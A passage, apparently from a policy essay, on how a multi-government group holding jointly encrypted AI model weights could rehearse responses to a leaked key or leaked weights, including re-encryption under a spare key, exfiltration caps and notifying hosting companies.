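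A group should also rehearse its response to a leaked key. It can generate a spare joint key in advance and keep the spare shares in different safes from the current ones. If it suspects a leak, each site encrypts its already encrypted file again with a new AES key, wraps that key under the spare public key, and then destroys the singly encrypted file. The sites don't have to open the first layer, so the group doesn't have to gather six governments first. At the speed of CryptoTensors' decryption step, encrypting a terabyte would take about three minutes, or longer if the drives are slow. Under a 4-gigabyte daily cap, a thief who had started copying the day before would have 0.4% of a one-terabyte file.

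If the plaintext weights leak, the group needs to know who will inform other governments and which hosting companies to contact. Meta sent its notice to GitHub three and a half weeks after announcing LLaMA, when the weights had been circulating by torrent for more than a week. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the most useful step is probably to run the group's own copy on important software at once and fix what it finds, because the thief can run the same search. Six keyholders would have to approve that within hours, so they should agree on it in advance.
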